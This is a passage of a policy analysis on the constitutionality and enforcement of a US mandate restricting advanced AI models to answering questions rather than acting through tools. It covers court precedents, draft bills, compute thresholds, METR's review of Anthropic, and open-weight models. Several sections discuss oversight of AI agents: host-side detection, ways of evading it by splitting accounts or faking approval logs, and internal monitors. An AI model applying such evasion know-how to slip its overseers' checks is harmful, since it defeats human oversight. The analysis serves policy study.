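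Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless argues that the ruling improves technology companies' chances, because it confirms that the First Amendment covers some code. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is covered automatically or needs further signs of expression. The Sixth Circuit's approach lets a programmer establish coverage almost automatically, while the Third Circuit's requires evidence. A national mandate could therefore face different tests in Ohio and New Jersey.

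### Moody, TikTok and Garcia

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards is engaged in expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful.

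The Court sent both cases back because the companies had attacked the laws as a whole. A challenger who does that must show that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, which can be very hard. In June 2026 the Florida judge sent that state's law to trial although he thought it impossible to obey (Masnick 2026, *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*). A tool-only mandate would have many legitimate uses, such as stopping agents from emptying bank accounts, so a developer would struggle to get all of it struck down in advance. Developers would more likely win exceptions for their own products one at a time.

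*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law affected speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what they posted. The Court also gave weight to Congress's predictions about a danger that had not yet fully materialised, which helps anyone defending a law aimed at future AI systems. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and foreign control of an app is an unusual fact.

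*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The Florida judge was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's words were speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman finds this odd, since a company that does not claim to be the publisher has no clear free-speech role of its own. The parties settled before trial, so the judge never had to finish the analysis.

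### State AI laws in 2026

State laws against deceptive AI images in elections have done badly in court. In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" because it discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In September another judge ruled against Montana's law, but only for the former state lawmaker and the political committee that had sued (O'Neil, 2026). Both laws covered political messages, which courts protect most strongly, so the rulings are weak evidence of how courts would treat a law on bank payments. But laws regulating what an AI system may tell voters could face similar challenges.

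Minnesota's law is closer to a rule about design. Since 1 August it has barred software developers, among others, from letting users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph does not. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a few days before the law took effect, calling it a content-based ban on speech and the tools for producing it. The state relied on *Moody*, arguing that xAI was challenging the whole law while effectively conceding that it had many valid applications.

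On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He did not decide the free-speech question. He said a company that feared such harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement while it hears the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether the judges doubt the law or only wanted to keep things as they were. Their eventual decision may be the first from an appeals court on whether a state can forbid a generative AI system to have a particular ability.

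In a ruling that could help regulators, a federal judge in California declined in August to suspend a law that limits children's access to personalised feeds. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, strongly criticises the judge for protecting a company's decision to block posts but not its decision to recommend them. If higher courts accept this distinction, a developer that teaches its model to refuse certain requests would have a better claim to protection than one whose model predicts what a user wants.

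### Are answers and weights speech?

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should protect what AI systems produce, mainly because users exercise their own rights to read and speak through chatbots. The right to read doesn't depend on whether the speaker has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist literature from abroad, regardless of the senders' rights.

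Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that *Moody* protects developers' choices of training data, objectives and guardrails, as it protects a platform's choice of posts. The free-speech group FIRE warned in a brief in the *Garcia* case (2025) that if AI output had no protection, the government would have almost unlimited power over it. This is the best practical argument for protection, because a state could otherwise forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

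Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that no person means what a model says, because the developer cannot predict the words and the user has not yet read them. He would give rules about outputs milder scrutiny than rules about human speech. His argument about the developer is strong for a general chatbot, but it weakens as developers exert more control. A company that trains its model to give one particular answer about abortion has chosen a message, even if it did not choose the exact words. The argument also leaves largely intact the listeners' claim, the one the *Garcia* judge was willing to accept.

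The Ninth Circuit had already considered a similar question about a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, reasoning that authors would be afraid to share ideas if they had to guarantee them. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit said a chart was like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. A judge who followed *Winter* might reject strict liability for a chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms but accept it for an AI agent that ordered the wrong mushrooms for a restaurant.

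Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than a model's answers do. In a 2024 article for *Lawfare*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, because computers, not people, read them. The Third Circuit's test supports this view. A company that publishes weights so that businesses can run them would find it hard to show an expressive use.

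Defenders of open models can answer that researchers study weights to learn how a network represents facts or why it refuses a question, and that publishing weights lets others check scientific claims. This is a good argument for protecting a researcher who shares weights with a paper. If it covered everyone who publishes weights, though, it would also cover people who sell padlocks, since a locksmith can learn from a padlock. Published weights also work as soon as someone loads them into free software, whereas Bernstein submitted Snuffle without an essential part, so it could not encrypt anything.

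Any programmer can read and learn from the short loop that turns a model into an agent, which is not true of the model's weights. A ban on publishing the loop would therefore be harder to defend than a ban on publishing the weights, even though the loop contains almost none of the system's ability and the weights are far more dangerous.

### One mandate, four drafts

Suppose Congress wants a tool-only rule for advanced models and considers four ways to write it.

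| Draft | Rule | Closest precedent | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody may reward an advanced model in training for completing tasks with software tools | *O'Brien*, with *Moody* against it | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny |
| Weights | Nobody may publish the weights of an advanced model that can work as an agent | *Corley* | Intermediate scrutiny, or less under the Third Circuit's test |
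| Tool access | Nobody may let an advanced model move money or change someone else's computer system unless a person approves that action | *Vartuli* and *Arcara* | Rational basis |
| Licence | Nobody may release an advanced model until an agency certifies that it only answers questions | *Bernstein* and *Freedman* | Prior restraint, if a release is speech |

The government would argue that the training ban regulates conduct, because a training run is a computation on a company's own machines and communicates nothing to anyone. The Supreme Court has never held that a scientific experiment is itself speech. Barthold's supporters would reply that choosing what to reward is an editorial decision. Even if a judge agreed, intermediate scrutiny would probably apply, because the rule doesn't refer to any topic or opinion.

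The breadth of the ban would then matter most. The version in the table leaves developers free to train ordinary chatbots. A wider one based on LawZero's principle would cover almost every chatbot, even those that only talk, and a judge could easily find that it burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Closing the imitation loophole would be even riskier legally. A rule against training on transcripts of agents at work looks content-based because it selects documents by subject, and the government would have to persuade a court that feeding text to a machine is different from reading it.

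*Corley* is a helpful precedent for the weights ban. The court treated a ban on posting the program DeCSS as content-neutral because the law targeted what the program did, and upheld the ban although DeCSS was already widely available online. The government did not have to choose the least restrictive means. The court also upheld a ban on linking to copies, but only where the person linking knew that the site held the program, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked in order to spread it. A mandate would need the same limits for people who link to banned weights.

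Unlike DeCSS, which did one thing, a capable model can answer millions of harmless questions. A ban on publishing its weights would block those uses too, just to prevent some people from building agents. The government could reply that people can still use the model through its developer's website, but that reply is weaker for a hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside company, or for a researcher who needs the weights themselves. An exemption for sharing weights among researchers would make the ban easier to defend. Extending the ban to papers that explain how to train such a model would make it much harder to defend, because the *Bernstein* panel thought that blocking the flow of scientific ideas struck at the heart of the First Amendment.

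**The limit on tool access** is the safest of the four. A payment conveys no message, and the *Vartuli* court held that instructions from a program to a machine are never protected speech. The law would apply whatever the model had said before it paid. Congress would need only a sensible reason, such as preventing fraud, and would not have to prove that the rule was the best available.

The rule still needs careful drafting because some of an agent's actions are speech. Requiring human approval before an AI system posted an article, emailed a newsletter or searched a library would burden the people who use the system to publish and read. The table's wording avoids this by covering only actions that involve money or other people's computers, but it would have to make clear that publishing a post through someone else's website does not count as changing their system. A legislator worried about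 floods of automated messages could add a limit on their number. That limit would be content-neutral but would still face intermediate scrutiny.

The licence is the hardest to defend because it also covers question-answering systems, the products with the best claim to be speech. If a court accepted that claim, the agency would have to decide within a short fixed time, and a refused developer would need a quick route to a judge. The agency would also bear the burden of proof. Stuart Russell's proposal for certification instead makes the developer prove that a system is safe, as does any licence based on the idea that nobody can show a capable planner to be safe.

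The government would compare its licence to an aircraft certificate or a building permit, which are not usually treated as censorship, even when the building will house a newspaper. Courts are more lenient with permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) did not require *Freedman*'s procedures for a permit to hold large events in a park, although officials still needed clear standards and courts had to be able to review their decisions. The comparison would be much stronger if the licence covered connecting a model to a bank rather than releasing it. *Vartuli* already allows a regulator to require registration for software whose instructions people are meant to follow mechanically.

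### Rules about what a model may say

Anyone can turn a good AI adviser into an agent with a few lines of code, so some legislators may also want to restrict the advice itself. A statute might forbid models to write executable commands, or to answer when a user asks for the next step towards a goal. Cohen and colleagues' ban would come close to restricting advice in some cases, since it covers a program that only prints a ten-year plan for a person to carry out.

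Rules restricting an AI system's answers would probably face strict scrutiny, because an official would have to read an answer to know whether it broke the law. Preventing a system from escaping human control is surely a compelling interest, but the government would have difficulty showing that such rules are the least restrictive means. A developer's lawyer would ask why Congress had not first tried limiting the system's access to tools. A strong defense of that limit would make restrictions on answers harder to justify.

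The government would reply that the cap cannot work when people can convert a downloaded model at home in an afternoon. That may be true, but judges applying strict scrutiny want proof, and a prediction like the one the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok* would probably not be enough. The most persuasive evidence would come from a serious attempt to enforce the cap.

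## Detecting and punishing violations

Assessing enforcement requires a settled rule, so this section assumes that Congress has adopted the limit on tool access, which bars anyone from letting an advanced model move money or change someone else's computer system unless a person approves the action. It also assumes that Congress has banned training advanced models for such work. A regulator could look for violations in the training run, at the company that hosts the model, or in what users do with it.

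### The training run

Large training runs are hard to hide. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 30,000 chips, and costs about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. Only the developer has the reward records an inspector would need to learn what the run was for. But chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers know roughly how big it was, so the developer cannot easily deny that it happened. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have created a review office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing together, and such an office could compare all these records.

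The records would not reveal the cheapest ways of making an agent. Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 retraining an open-weight model to act, and a cloud bill of that size is too common to stand out. Writing a loop around a finished model involves no training, so it leaves no training record.

### Computing power as a trigger

Most current laws and bills decide whom to supervise by the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate before the run starts. The table compares two laws in force with four proposals. Two of the proposals date from July 2026. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on the 21st, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan followed two days later with the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee.

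| Law or bill | Who is covered | What the government gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Documents, and access to test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Models above 10^26; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
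| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26; more duties for the largest developers | Audit results and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Warner | Models able to do seriously dangerous tasks | The model's weights, 21 days before release | At least $100,000 per day |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause on systems at or above 10^25 | Development plans, and a decision before release | Prison in some cases |
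| Khanna (summary only) | Mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | Licence applications and reports from resident auditors | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards |

At the prices above, 10^25 operations cost under $6 million, which many start-ups can afford. The higher threshold limits supervision to fewer, richer firms. PolicyRisk explains that the FRONTIER Act counts major updates with the original training, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting one run into several.

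Training compute does not measure what scaffolding and computation during use add to a model. A regulator could try to count the computation of each use as well, but Osogami argues that this would be difficult for several reasons. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with computation during use than with computation during training. Separate people can run copies of the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. An agent that keeps learning also mixes training with use.

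Warner's bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. It sets no numerical threshold, and a new board would develop the tests. This wording could cover a modest model that becomes dangerous when run in a loop, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until somebody had tested the model. The EU's approach is more practical because developers can check its numerical threshold in advance, and the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. Both approaches only select which firms to inspect, and the definition of an agent must determine whether those firms have broken the law.

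### The company that hosts the model

A company that runs a model for customers can see every request, which account sent it and when, and often which tools the customer's program offered the model. These records would show the rapid, repetitive calls typical of an agent.

The host does not see what a customer does with the model's reply. If a model outputs a payment command, the customer's program may send it to the bank, to a clerk for approval, or to an imaginary account in a test. Some business customers' contracts also forbid the host from keeping their text. A customer who wants to avoid attention can split the work among several accounts or insert random delays.

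Detection would also flag innocent customers. Suppose a host has a million business accounts, of which 10,000 run unlawful agents. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9,500 offenders and 9,900 law-abiding customers, so cutting off every flagged account would punish more innocent firms than guilty ones. The host could instead ask flagged customers to explain themselves, and report the ones who don't. American banks already file reports on suspicious transactions, which investigators follow up.

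### The user

The user holds the most direct evidence, namely the scaffolding, the bank credentials and the log of approvals. An investigator with a warrant can read the code to see whether the program waits for a person's approval. But investigators usually don't apply for a warrant until someone complains, and nobody has a reason to complain about a firm whose unlawful agent pays its bills correctly.

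The log can also help detect a clerk who approves payments without reading them. If it records two hundred approvals in seven minutes, the clerk spent about two seconds on each. A statute could presume that nobody reviewed a payment approved that fast unless the employer proves otherwise. Firms could respond by programming a pause between approvals, which would slow the clerk down without ensuring that the payments were read.

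Whoever controls the log can falsify it. US truck drivers used to record their hours on paper, and many cheated. Since December 2017, most of them have had to use a device connected to the engine, which records when the truck moves. For payments, the bank could similarly keep the record and require a separate confirmation from the clerk's own phone. The bank would still be fooled if the clerk gave the phone's code to the agent.

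Employees are another source of evidence. A rule against secret internal agents would probably depend heavily on them, because outsiders would have no reason to suspect anything. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June, included protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Licences, auditors and stopping a run

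Khanna's proposal has the strongest inspection powers of the six. According to Stan, a federal agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches and sealed test environments, and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Stan worked from a report on Khanna's summary and had not seen a bill, so the limits on these powers are unknown.

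The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. They learn how the plant normally runs and notice when something is abnormal. An auditor who spent months in an AI laboratory could likewise learn which internal agents hold which credentials.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead. The Commerce Department would license them, and the largest developers would have to undergo an independent audit every year. According to PolicyRisk, developers could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets but would have to keep unredacted copies and give them to the government. The bill's incident rules extend to catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). An annual audit would often come too late to enforce a rule about agents, since a firm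 can build an agent in an afternoon and delete it before the auditor arrives.

Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and the software needed to run it three weeks before release. The agency could then add its own scaffolding and test the model as an agent. But the requirement applies only when a developer is about to put the model on the market, so the agency would not get to test an agent used only in-house.

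Regulators can stop a training run only if they learn about it early enough, and a 39-day run leaves little time to investigate. Licensing solves this by making the developer apply first. Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would need similar advance notice. A mistaken order that left 30,000 chips idle, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost the developer about $1.4 million a day.

Warner's minimum fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, about 7% of that figure. His bill would also give an offender seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over, so a developer that skipped the tests could pay nothing the first time it was caught. The European maximum is much larger, at 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

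A regulator could also ask a court to order a company to delete an unlawful model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete the face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Deletion hurts a company that has spent $56 million on a training run, but it accomplishes little if the company has already published the weights.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

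The best evidence about outside inspection comes from a company that agreed to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. Anthropic could decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models itself.

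METR found things the public could not have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible, and one of the company's indicators came to 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because that conclusion relied on a weak staff survey.

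An inspector with access to internal documents can catch a company describing a borderline result in the most favorable terms. This matters for any law with a numerical limit, because a firm at 1.97 has a strong incentive to report "less than 2".

Anthropic's redactions meant the public could check very little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

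Compulsory inspection would remove part of this problem, because the agency would see everything even if the public didn't. A prosecutor would still have to show a jury the evidence, but judges have long experience of protecting trade secrets in court. The uncertainty is harder to remove. METR's own team did not agree unanimously about the speed-up, and divided expert opinion can support a warning or a licence condition much more easily than a criminal conviction.

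Voluntary access also varies between inspections. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw working text. Anthropic's later arrangement gave METR more records but no access to models. An inspector enforcing a tool-only mandate would want both records and model access, to learn what the agents had done and what they could do.

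Some of the necessary records probably exist already. METR's home page lists tests it has run on the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. A regulator could demand the output of such systems and look for actions that no person approved, though it would depend on the companies' monitors to detect those actions.

### Open-weight and foreign models

None of these measures reaches a person who runs a downloaded model at home. That leaves enforcement to the services the model connects to. A bank can refuse payment requests from unregistered software, and an email provider can block an account that sends ten thousand messages. But an agent that breaks into a poorly defended system faces no such check, and it is one of the agents a legislator would most want to stop.

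Penalties aimed at release don't fit open weights either. Warner's fine runs for each day that a model "controlled by that person" is available, and a developer could argue that it stopped controlling the model when it published the weights. After publication, it also could never fully withdraw the model, as the bill requires of offenders who want to avoid the fine. The government would therefore have to test an open-weight model before publication.

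Models made abroad raise a problem of jurisdiction, because American inspectors cannot enter a Chinese laboratory without an agreement between the two governments. Khanna called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", as Roll Call reported during the Chinese president's visit to Washington. Controls on chip exports may slow foreign developers, but they cannot show what those developers train with the chips they have.

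On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were already adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

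A tool-only mandate could still be enforced against Airbnb, even though the Chinese developer is out of reach. Airbnb has auditors, bank accounts and employees who might report violations, and a rule about what a system may do would apply to it no matter who trained the model. A rule that put the duty on developers would not cover the same agent. The chairs' estimate of how long removal would take suggests that Congress would have to give firms time to comply, or let them keep the model and remove its permissions.

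The chairs' other remedy, building up American open models, would help against espionage but would not help enforce a tool-only law, because people can run an American open-weight model privately just as easily as a foreign one.

### Which government could act

A federal mandate would need a Justice Department willing to enforce it. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described the technology as a race with China, according to Roll Call. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). The White House did issue an order on advanced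 AI and security on 1 June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). But an administration that opposes robust regulation would be unlikely to prosecute many firms for running useful agents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the penalties themselves. A tool-only mandate could copy this as a partial remedy, so that enforcement would not depend entirely on one reluctant department.

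States could also pass their own mandates unless the federal government blocks them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so only Congress or the courts could override one.

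The Great American AI Act draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an accompanying document listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the draft would "federalize". Under the draft's wording, a state could not ban training models on agent tasks, but could require a clerk to approve an agent's payments. A state ban on selling a model together with agent software would lead to a lawsuit, in which the developer would argue that designing the product was development and the state would argue that selling it was deployment.

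The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company can avoid these powers by staying out of the European market, and the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

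The AI Act doesn't forbid agents, so the Commission could punish a provider for managing an agent's risks badly but not for building the agent. The rules for agents also remain unclear. *AI Agents Under EU Law* noted in April 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools.

### Whether a few large developers are enough

Many legislators would accept partial enforcement. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. There is a fairly strong case for limiting a tool-only mandate to the same companies. They train the models that most agents are built on, and they have offices to inspect and money to pay fines. If they stopped selling agents and cut off customers who built agents, most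 people would not bother to build their own.

One objection to enforcing the law against only four or five companies is that their customers would go elsewhere. American firms have already adopted Chinese models to save money and gain flexibility, and a ban on the leading American agents would give them a much stronger reason to do so. Enforcement could then reduce those companies' sales by more than it reduced the number of agents in use. The remaining agents would run on models from developers that American regulators could not inspect.

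Regulators could also enforce the rule against large users. A few thousand banks, retailers and software firms could account for much of the commercial use of agents, and regulators already visit many of them. This would miss small firms and individuals, but they matter mainly if the rule is meant to keep AI systems from escaping human control, and even then the danger depends on how capable their models are.

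Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind the leading closed ones. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models can do tasks about three times as long as the open-weight models can. Regulating only the leaders would cover the most dangerous systems today, but within six months the agents it didn't cover would be as capable as those systems are now. This would give a government about six months to prepare for each new level of ability. The lead would shrink if the mandate slowed only the large developers, although it might last longer if open-weight developers depend on copying the leading models.
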